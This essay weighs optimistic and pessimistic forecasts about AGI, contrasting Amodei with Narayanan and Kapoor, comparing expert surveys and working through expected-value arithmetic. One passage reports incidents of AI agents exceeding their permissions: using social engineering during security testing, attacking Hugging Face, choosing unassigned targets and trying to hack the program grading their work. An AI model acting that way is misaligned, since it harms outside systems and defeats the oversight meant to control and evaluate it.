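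Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If flourishing means health, wealth and life satisfaction, and the AI keeps providing them, he is right. Someone who thinks self-government is part of a good life would count the loss of influence as a harm even if everyone were content. They might still accept that loss in exchange for a cure for cancer, depending on how much they value self-government.

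People who care only about comfort also have a reason to want influence, because it lets them correct mistakes. Suppose the institutions looking after people have a 1% chance each year of turning against their interests, or about a 63% chance over a century. The damage may last a few years if people can vote a bad government out, but it may never end if they have permanently lost their influence. Relative disempowerment could therefore look like a success for decades and still do more harm than good, even when judged only by life satisfaction.

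Absolute disempowerment would do more harm than good by almost any standard, since people who can't afford food are worse off however large the economy is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could lead to job losses and then leave people unable to meet their basic needs. In a rich economy, though, people who lose their wages go hungry only if owners and governments fail to share the wealth.

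## The case of experts who expect AGI to benefit people

Even some optimists expect machines to take over most paid work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economy will stop making sense. But he also thinks it could defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, are hopeful because they think AI will change the economy so slowly that people will have time to adapt and will stay in charge.

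Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a world in which "everything goes right", while Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome. Neither forecast comes with a probability, so neither can be compared directly with an estimate such as a 10% chance of extinction. Someone could give AI a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and still agree with everything Amodei predicts for the other 70%.

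### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. It would have no body, but it could direct laboratory robots or human technicians.

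He doesn't think this would transform the world immediately. Cells grow at their own speed, data may be missing, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits also slow change, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

Amodei bases his case for rapid medical progress on the claim that a few tools and techniques, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for more than half of all progress in biology. About one new one appears each year. He thinks a shortage of talented researchers is the main limit on such discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them, on small budgets, and years later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one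 another, so millions of AI systems could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that they would come at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because he chose it in hindsight. A brilliant biologist in 1990 would have had hundreds of other bacterial oddities to investigate, and most would have produced nothing useful.

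Clinical trials are an obstacle, but Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients, so a drug that works very well needs a much smaller trial. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months. But Covid was widespread, whereas a drug to prevent Alzheimer's might need years of follow-up however well it worked. For drugs against ageing, he hopes researchers will find biological markers that show sooner whether a treatment works.

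Some of his predictions go further than the trends he cites. He says cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and notes that death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), 87% in 100 years and 95% in almost 150 years. He also suggests life expectancy could double to 150, since it nearly doubled in the 20th century. As he acknowledges, that earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children, while the next doubling would require slowing ageing itself. LEAP's median expert forecast an American life expectancy of only 95 in 2100, even with rapid AI progress.

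Amodei expects similarly faster progress in treating mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. This part of his forecast could matter most for life satisfaction, because effective treatments would directly change how people feel.

He is less sure about poverty, because economies depend on human decisions and corruption can defeat good plans. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies grow by 20% a year, twice as fast as the East Asian economies he cites as a precedent. Sub-Saharan Africa would then reach China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At 20% growth, the region's income of about $2,000 per person would rise to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is around $13,000, so catching up would take about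 ten years even in the dream scenario, and longer if the population grew.

His optimism mostly doesn't extend to people's political and economic position. He sees no strong reason to believe AI favours democracy or peace, and he worries it will improve propaganda and surveillance. He thinks workers will do well while AI handles only 90% of a job, because the remaining 10% becomes more valuable. Later, he thinks society may need a universal basic income or something stranger, such as an economy of AI systems that hands out resources to people. He admits the outcome could be exploitative.

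He worries less about meaning, which he thinks comes mostly from relationships. He enjoys swimming and video games even though other people are better at them. That is a good answer to the fear that life without a job would be empty, but it doesn't address who would hold power if nobody needed human workers.

Amodei sets no explicit test for his forecast, but his reasoning implies one. If powerful AI has been in use for five years and major biological discoveries are hardly more frequent than before, extra intelligence must matter less than he thinks. People could disagree about when the five years began. However, Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036.

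### The argument for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades, which gives institutions time to adjust. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, since they describe electricity and the internet the same way. In their view, AI changes people's lives only after researchers invent new methods, companies develop them into useful products, and people adopt those products. Each of these stages has its own limits on how fast it can go.

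AI products take time to develop because success in testing often doesn't carry over to real use. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Developers also can't learn quickly by trial and error where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop.

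Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners did not gain much from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see something similar with generative AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults used it, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it, and the estimated productivity gain was under 1%.

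They expect people to keep working because the tasks machines take over become cheap and people move on to tasks machines can't yet do. More and more jobs would consist of directing and checking AI. They also distinguish capability from power, in a passage Wladawsky-Berger quotes. For example, a program could be better than any finance director at planning a company's spending and still have no authority to move its money. This distinction supports their claim that people can keep control, but competition might push companies to give AI that authority anyway, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

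If people are still needed, they keep their bargaining power and whatever purpose they find in a job, though supervising software all day could be dull. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic mainly about human control of AI, and they still expect the usual drawbacks of new technology under capitalism, such as inequality.

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework behind the forecast correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity. He gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but added that he wasn't losing sleep over it. The keynote appears in AI as Normal Technology (2026), the newsletter he writes with Kapoor. Amodei believes recursive self-improvement has already started.

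Rapid adoption of AI in hospitals, courts or other places where errors do serious harm would also count against Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view, as would a lasting fall in demand for human work across many occupations at once. Smaller surprises might not change their minds, because their paper AI as Normal Technology describes its own worldview as "almost tautological".

### Two different futures

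| | Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI becomes | Smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Far more advanced than in 2025, but not "superintelligent" |
| When the main effects come | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Over decades |
| Paid work | Lasts for a while, then the economy needs a new basis | Continues, with more of it spent controlling AI |
| Who is in control | Depends on political choices | People and organizations |
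| Why people benefit | Science speeds up | Society has time to adapt |

Amodei predicts cures, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict secure jobs, but none of them predicts both. AI able to do a century of biology in a decade could probably also do most office work. If AI instead spreads as slowly as electricity did, many people who are ill today will die before it helps them. Both sides might still answer "positive" in a poll like Pew Research Center's, where 56% of experts did, so that figure may combine forecasts that can't all come true.

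The disagreement might be mostly about speed. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan's comments as describing a gradual path, over a few decades, to something like AGI that could replace people in much of what they do. If that is right, "normal" is a strange word for it, and the secure jobs may not last. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the period they describe, and compare predicting it to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. That is a reasonable limit for a forecast, but it leaves open whether AI would be good for people in the long run.

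They also draw different conclusions from the slowness of institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He fears that AI will race ahead while governments deliberate. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions will hold AI back. Whether institutions can slow a particular use of AI depends largely on whether that use needs anyone's cooperation. A new drug needs a regulator's approval and doctors willing to prescribe it, but AI agents can attack a website without anyone's permission.

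### Adoption and runaway agents in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how much of people's work changes, so the rapid growth in weekly LLM use among American adults doesn't refute it. Someone who asks an LLM for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user. The estimate of working hours they rely on is now two years old, so it can't show whether use is still light.

Some companies have adopted AI far more deeply. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. In June, Amodei wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, only four years after models could barely produce a coherent line. This suggests deep adoption doesn't always take decades. But AI companies are the easiest case, because they build the tools, employ enthusiasts and can test code easily. The figures also come from companies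 that sell coding assistants.

An AI that writes most of the code isn't necessarily doing most of the job, because someone still has to decide what to build and whether it works. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a 2026 essay arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. Another essay from that year reports, based on two case studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases can't settle much, especially with models improving so quickly. So far, the evidence from software seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs better than their view of speed.

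AI agents that exceed their permissions are a bigger problem for these experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorization. In one, an agent used social engineering (manipulating people) during permitted security testing. Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a swarm that chose targets nobody had given it and tried to hack the program grading its work.

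Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, so how fast developers improve their methods isn't directly relevant. But the Hugging Face attack took place during a test and reached an outside company, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented it.

The harm was small, however, and the lesson may be an ordinary one about security. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the agents' written explanations are poor evidence of malicious intent. He thinks the model was more likely using familiar science fiction themes to justify its actions afterwards. He may be right, but an agent can break into a company without malicious intent.

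Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that societies learn from such failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs on trading. That reply works as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

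### Why an optimist might want to slow down

Amodei still expects the benefits he described in 2024, but in September 2026 he called for companies to improve their models more slowly, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its successors. He wants outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

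A little algebra shows how this fits with expecting enormous benefits. Let *T* be the number of years of benefits people would enjoy if all went well, and *d* the length of a delay. Let *p* be the risk of a catastrophe that destroys all the benefits if nobody slows down, and *q* the risk after a delay. If every year of benefits is worth the same, waiting is better when

(1 − q) × (T − d) > (1 − p) × T

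so the longest delay worth accepting is

d = T × [1 − (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

The size of the yearly benefit cancels out because it multiplies both sides. If AI would cure twice as many diseases, the losses from a year's delay and from a catastrophe would both double. The values below are invented.

| Risk without a delay | Risk after a delay | Years of benefits at stake | Longest delay worth accepting |
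|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 5.3 years |
| 10% | 5% | 40 | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 9% | 100 | 1.1 years |
| 25% | 1% | 100 | 24 years |

Waiting two years would be worthwhile if it halved a 10% risk, but not if it lowered the risk by only one percentage point. The 40-year row is closer to the view of someone who cares only about people alive today. Some of them would die waiting for a cure, as Amodei's father did a few years before doctors could cure his disease.

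In this calculation, people can change the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". But he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Instead he proposes laws that would require risk assessments and audits and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

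Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement, and he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to help bring about an agreement. Amodei's colleague Jack Clark also thinks a slowdown would probably be good if the world could manage it. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) expects development to continue at "breakneck" speed without a coordinated global slowdown.

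If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, people would lose less from slower development than it seems, since hospitals and schools have yet to absorb existing models. They still oppose drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence, because they think such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### Unequal gains, interested forecasters and history

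A common objection is that the rich will get most of the benefits. Amodei replies that markets tend to make valuable technologies cheaper, as they did with mobile phones, and that some treatments are easy to distribute. A malaria vaccine that worked after one dose would be much simpler to deliver than treatment for every infection. His reply is persuasive for medicine. Even if the rich gained 40 years of life and everyone else gained 20, nobody's health would be worse. Wages are different, because a worker who loses her income to a machine is worse off unless someone compensates her. Amodei calls inequality of wealth the harder problem and has no settled answer to it.

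Developers also have an interest in optimism. Amodei's company was preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He says he usually avoids talking about AI's benefits because it can sound like propaganda. Some people read the September essay as marketing for the share sale, Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, although Amodei's warnings might seem more trustworthy because slower progress should hurt his business. A coordinated slowdown could also protect the companies already in the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor don't run an AI company, but they are turning their essay into a book, and their reputations depend partly on being right. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. A biologist can check Amodei's claims about CRISPR without trusting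 him, and in Pew Research Center's survey, university researchers were nearly as hopeful as company employees.

The last objection is that earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI. AI can advise companies on how to reorganize around it, which electric motors couldn't do for factory owners, so it might take less than the 40 years that electrification took. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that factory owners lacked more than good advice, and that companies would still have to retrain people, satisfy regulators and find out what works.

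Amodei also draws on history, pointing out that civilization survived the shifts to farming, feudalism and industry. He suspects it can survive another. But those shifts took generations, and rulers still needed people to work and fight after each one. The shift he expects might take a decade or two, and the economy might not need human labour at all by the end of it.

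## How to weigh the pessimistic and optimistic forecasts

Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to benefit the United States, while the median researcher in AI Impacts' latest survey gave extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Other forecasts cover only benefits or only harms. Amodei describes what happens if everything goes right, whereas *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveys 272 specialists on 24 ways AI could do harm.

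| Who answered | AI or AGI | Period | Net or gross | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, Pew Research Center, 2024 | AI | 20 years | Net | Share expecting a negative or positive impact on the US | 35% negative, 17% positive |
| AI experts, Pew Research Center, 2024 | AI | 20 years | Net | Same | 15% negative, 56% positive |
| Experts invited by Elon University, 2025 | AI | By 2035 | Net, for agency only | Share expecting more negative or more positive change | 44% negative, 29% positive |
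| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | HLMI | No deadline | Net | Share giving good outcomes more probability than bad | 68% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | AI | No deadline | Gross | Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 10% |
| LEAP's experts, 2026 | AI | 20 years | Net | Share expecting a positive impact on the US | 57.5% |
| LEAP's experts, 2026 | Close to AGI by 2030 | By 2100 | Gross | Median probability that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 10% |
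| Most LEAP groups, 2026 | AI, slow or rapid progress | 2040 | Net | Median forecast of world life satisfaction (5.44 in 2025) | 5.5 to 5.6 |
| Sceptics and worried forecasters, 2023 | AI | By 2100 | Gross | Median probability of existential catastrophe | 0.12% and 20% |
| Saeri and colleagues' specialists, 2025 | AI | By 2030 | Gross | Mean probability of catastrophic harm, for each risk separately | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
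| Amodei, 2024 | "Powerful AI" | 5 to 10 years after it arrives | Mostly benefits | What happens if all goes well | No probability |

### Which conflicts are real

A researcher could truthfully tell Pew Research Center that the next twenty years will probably go well for the United States and tell AI Impacts that AI has a 10% chance of eventually leading to human extinction or disempowerment. She could also tell Elon University that she expects people to lose agency without contradicting herself, if she thinks better medicine will outweigh that loss.

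The widest gap in the table is between two surveys that estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues' specialists gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. LEAP's median expert gave AI catastrophes of every kind a 0.3% chance, about one-seventieth of that. But LEAP counted only catastrophes that killed more than 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues counted those that caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something comparable.

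LEAP's question about a smaller disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) is more comparable. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050. If the yearly risk stayed constant, that would be about 18% over any five years, which is close to 21.5%. The comparison is rough because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million and LEAP counted only single events. Still, most of the seventyfold gap comes from the different definitions.

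Other disagreements remain even when people answer the same question. Pew Research Center asked the public and the experts the same question at about the same time, and a difference in willingness to reply probably doesn't explain the gap between their answers. The sceptics and the worried forecasters used the same definition and deadline and argued for eight weeks, but their probabilities still differed more than 150-fold. Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how fast AI can change the economy, whichever survey question they are asked.

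### A survey that counts only harm

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and needed either two years of work on AI risk or three substantial publications about it. Some volunteered through a public form. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

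For every risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The mean probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks without new safeguards, and for five with them.

NDTV merged 18 separate results into one when it reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI. Each of the 18 risks exceeded a 10% threshold, and Saeri and colleagues say they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. Taken at face value, their figures imply that this chance is at least 21.5%, the probability of the most likely risk. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). They almost certainly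 aren't independent, since a plague designed with AI would count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI will either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. This is closer to the results, but a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also count. One participant thought AI-assisted financial scams had already passed the threshold because they cost more than $20 billion a year, presumably reasoning that this adds up to $100 billion over five years.

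The study's closest risk to a loss of standing is power centralization, in which power and resources collect in the hands of those who own or control powerful AI. Its mean probability of catastrophe was 18% without new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12% to 25%) and 11% with them. When all participants chose up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included this one, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One participant called it stubborn because the companies that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. But these scores also reflect other harms. Another participant assigned points to the "severe" level, one below catastrophic, because investors would lose money if large companies crushed promising start-ups.

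Saeri and colleagues defined loss of human agency as people handing key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce their control, which might leave them unable to shape a fulfilling life. It did not rank among the five most severe risks. With pragmatic safeguards, every risk had an estimated probability of catastrophe of at least 5%, and loss of human agency was not among the five above 10%, so its probability was between about 5% and 10%. One participant estimated 10% without safeguards and 5% with them, arguing that cheap measures do little for users who delegate badly. Another feared that millions of AI agents would form a system that nobody understood and that people depended on too much to switch off.

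A third participant said that if people hand their decisions to tools owned by two companies, they may get worse at thinking for themselves while the owners gain influence over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, but this version could happen with only a couple of very popular products.

The scale may have missed some of the experts' worry about agency, because it covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, but not losing the ability to run one's own life. The woman whose assistant chooses her job and flat has lost no money or rights, so a participant who pictured her might reasonably have put most of the points on "negligible". According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were also told to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, which favours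 risks with obvious harms.

This study can't show whether AI's benefits would outweigh its harms, because the scale starts at negligible harm and leaves out benefits. An AI that cured malaria but enabled $100 billion of fraud would be rated a catastrophe. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their lost pay would reach the catastrophic level even in a future where people were flourishing.

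Another participant asked what the harm should be compared with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain patients look healthier than they are, so these patients miss out on transplants and some die. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, in which case some would have missed out anyway. Gross harm includes all of those deaths, while net harm excludes those that would have happened without the formula.

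The study can still help governments and companies decide which dangers to deal with first, which was its purpose. That decision depends more on how the dangers compare, such as whether concentrated power is a bigger danger than toxic content, than on whether AI is good overall.

### Putting a value on each outcome

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* ranks 24 AI risks by numbering the levels of harm from 1 to 5 and averaging those numbers, weighted by probability. A catastrophe therefore counts as only one point worse than severe harm, though the financial loss is at least ten times as large. Dangerous capabilities and the race between AI developers both scored 3.49, even though the probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for one and 16.6% for the other. Judging whether AGI will do more harm than good also requires assigning numbers to good outcomes, and the judgment can depend entirely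 on the numbers chosen.

This example uses AI Impacts' five outcomes with invented probabilities and values. An extremely bad outcome has a value of −*V*, where *V* is unspecified.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | +10 | +2.0 |
| On balance good | 35% | +2 | +0.7 |
| Neutral | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| On balance bad | 15% | −2 | −0.3 |
| Extremely bad | 10% | −*V* | −0.1*V* |

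The expected value is the sum of the last column:

2.4 − 0.1V

Good outcomes are forecast to be more than twice as likely as bad ones (55% to 25%), but AGI's expected value is still negative if an extremely bad outcome is more than 2.4 times as bad as an extremely good one is good.

Few people know their own *V*, but a gamble can reveal it. Imagine a button that produces either the extremely good outcome or the extremely bad one, while leaving it alone keeps things neutral. If *r* is the lowest chance of the good outcome at which someone would press it, then 10*r* = *V*(1 − *r*), so

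r = V ÷ (10 + V)

A *V* of 24 corresponds to 71%. Given the probabilities above, someone who would press the button at 60% should expect AGI to be good on balance, but someone who would insist on 90% has a *V* of 90 and should expect it to be very bad.

Müller and Bostrom published the mean probability for each outcome (24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%), which gives an expected value of 2.7 − 0.18*V*. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. If the other 91% were divided in the same proportions as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the expected value would be about 3.0 − 0.09*V*. The table also includes the 16.2% that AI Impacts got when it asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, with the remainder divided in the same way.

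| Probabilities | Chance of the worst outcome | AGI is a net negative if *V* exceeds | Equivalent odds on the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10% | 24 | 71% |
| Müller and Bostrom | 18% | 15 | 60% |
| AI Impacts 2023, five outcomes | 9% | 33 | 77% |
| AI Impacts 2023, direct question | 16.2% | 17 | 63% |

The assumption about the other 91% matters less than the wording of the question. Moving five percentage points from "extremely good" to "on balance good" would lower the 33 only to 29, while switching to the direct question would halve it. Two researchers with the same values could therefore use the same survey and still disagree about whether AGI is worth having.

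Means are the right averages for this calculation. If all the forecasters assign the same value to each outcome, using their mean probabilities gives the same result as averaging their separate expected values, but using their median probabilities may not.

### Objections to adding it all up

The calculation treats a neutral outcome as zero, but a future without AGI might be better or worse than neutral. If wars and pandemics would give that future a value of −1, AGI would only have to do better than −1, and the threshold for *V* in the invented example would rise from 24 to 34, whereas a value of +1 from ordinary science would lower the threshold to 14. Most surveys leave respondents to choose their own baseline.

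Some philosophers would also set *V* extremely high, because extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise be born. With a *V* of one million, even a 0.001% chance of extinction would outweigh all the benefits in the example, and nobody can estimate a risk that small. But an extremely good future would contain many of those same people, so its value should rise too, and counting future generations doesn't settle the matter by itself.

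Safety regulators often limit risk regardless of the benefits. For example, they cap the risk a dam may pose to people downstream, however cheap its electricity is. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many safety frameworks. Someone who agrees can oppose building AGI without deciding whether its expected value is positive.

Adding up gains and losses also lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. Participants in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and the companies that supply data and computing power to be the least. Many people would call it unfair for some to take a risk that falls mainly on others, even if the total were positive. Changing *V* can't resolve this objection, because *V* measures how bad an outcome is, not who agreed to risk it.

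These objections are good reasons not to treat a positive total as permission. But they don't justify going back to comparing only how likely good and bad outcomes are, since that treats extinction and a mildly disappointing century as equally bad. The threshold is the most useful result because it shows people how much their verdict depends on their values.

### Whom to trust on what

Engineers and computer scientists know most about what AI systems can do, though they have tended to underestimate progress. But they have no special knowledge of whether a government would share the profits of AI or hospitals would let software overrule doctors. Economists, historians and political scientists have studied how institutions responded to earlier changes, so their views should count for more on those questions.

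But knowing about institutions doesn't make someone good at predicting them. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, and in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they failed to beat even simple rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue. Experts who relied on one big theory did worse than those who drew on many. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that rests on a single idea, whether that idea is that competition always wins or that new technology always spreads slowly.

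The public should have the largest say in setting the values in the calculation above, because judging what makes a life good takes no special expertise. Anyone can judge whether she would accept less control over her life in exchange for ten more years of it. But no survey in the comparison included a question about what odds people would accept. Respondents gave an overall verdict, which mixes what they expect with how much they would mind it.

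Research on risk perception suggests that this mixing is common. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic described how groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths per year. Laypeople also cared about whether a hazard could kill many at once and whether those exposed had chosen it. Americans who expect AI to do harm may likewise be objecting to having companies impose it on them. If so, their answers would partly express what they value, which would make them weaker evidence about what will happen.

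A similar explanation might fit the gap between male and female experts in Pew Research Center's survey. In 1994 James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men in the United States rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than white women and nonwhite people of both sexes did. They suggested that white men might see less risk because they control more of the technology and benefit more from it. Half of Pew's experts were Asian, so the finding doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason not to treat the men's answers as the neutral ones.

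Self-interest can distort a forecast even when the forecaster is sincere. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's award. Students playing the injured party predicted much higher awards than those playing the defendant. The gap was far smaller when students learned their side only after reading the evidence, so self-interest seems to have affected how they read it.

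People at AI companies usually study the evidence about AI after they join, and safety researchers usually study it after deciding that AI is dangerous. Either group could therefore be biased even if its members are sincere.

People also find it hard to express small probabilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people spread probability too evenly over whatever categories a questionnaire offers. Dividing 100 points equally among five levels of harm puts 20% on catastrophe, which is close to the highest figure any of the 24 risks received. The results varied from risk to risk, so Saeri and colleagues' participants didn't simply divide their points equally. But the format probably raised the lowest estimates, because anyone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to leave the box empty or enter a decimal.

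AI Impacts' five-outcome question has the same weakness, but here the weakness should inflate the probability of extremely good outcomes as well as extremely bad ones. The two errors partly cancel in a net calculation, though not completely if *V* is well above 10. A survey that asks only about harms has no inflated probability of good outcomes to offset the inflated probability of bad ones.

### Should anyone average the groups?

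Averaging forecasts makes sense when people answer the same question and make different mistakes, because one person's excessive optimism offsets another's excessive pessimism. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median of all forecasts was more accurate than a typical forecaster's. Averaging also avoids the need to pick a favourite expert, and people tend to pick one who already agrees with them.

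Averaging forecasts can't remove mistakes that everyone shares. Nearly every group of forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, so combining their forecasts would have given another underestimate. Averaging is also meaningless when the numbers measure different things, such as the share of Americans who expect a negative impact (35%) and the probability of extinction or disempowerment (10%).

Even for a single question, the combined forecast depends on the averaging method. The sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% have an ordinary mean of 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which Rosenberg and colleagues used to combine two people's forecasts of a crux, gives 1.7%. The ordinary mean suits someone who thinks one group is basically right but can't tell which, while the geometric mean suits someone who thinks both groups are partly right and have erred in opposite directions.

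The ordinary mean seems more appropriate for the two groups in that debate, because they disagreed mainly about whether catastrophe requires several things to go wrong or survival requires several things to go right. A compromise between those views isn't obviously more likely to be correct than either one. Using the ordinary mean, someone who was 90% confident in the sceptics should still put the risk at about 2.1% (0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%), nearly eighteen times the sceptics' own figure.
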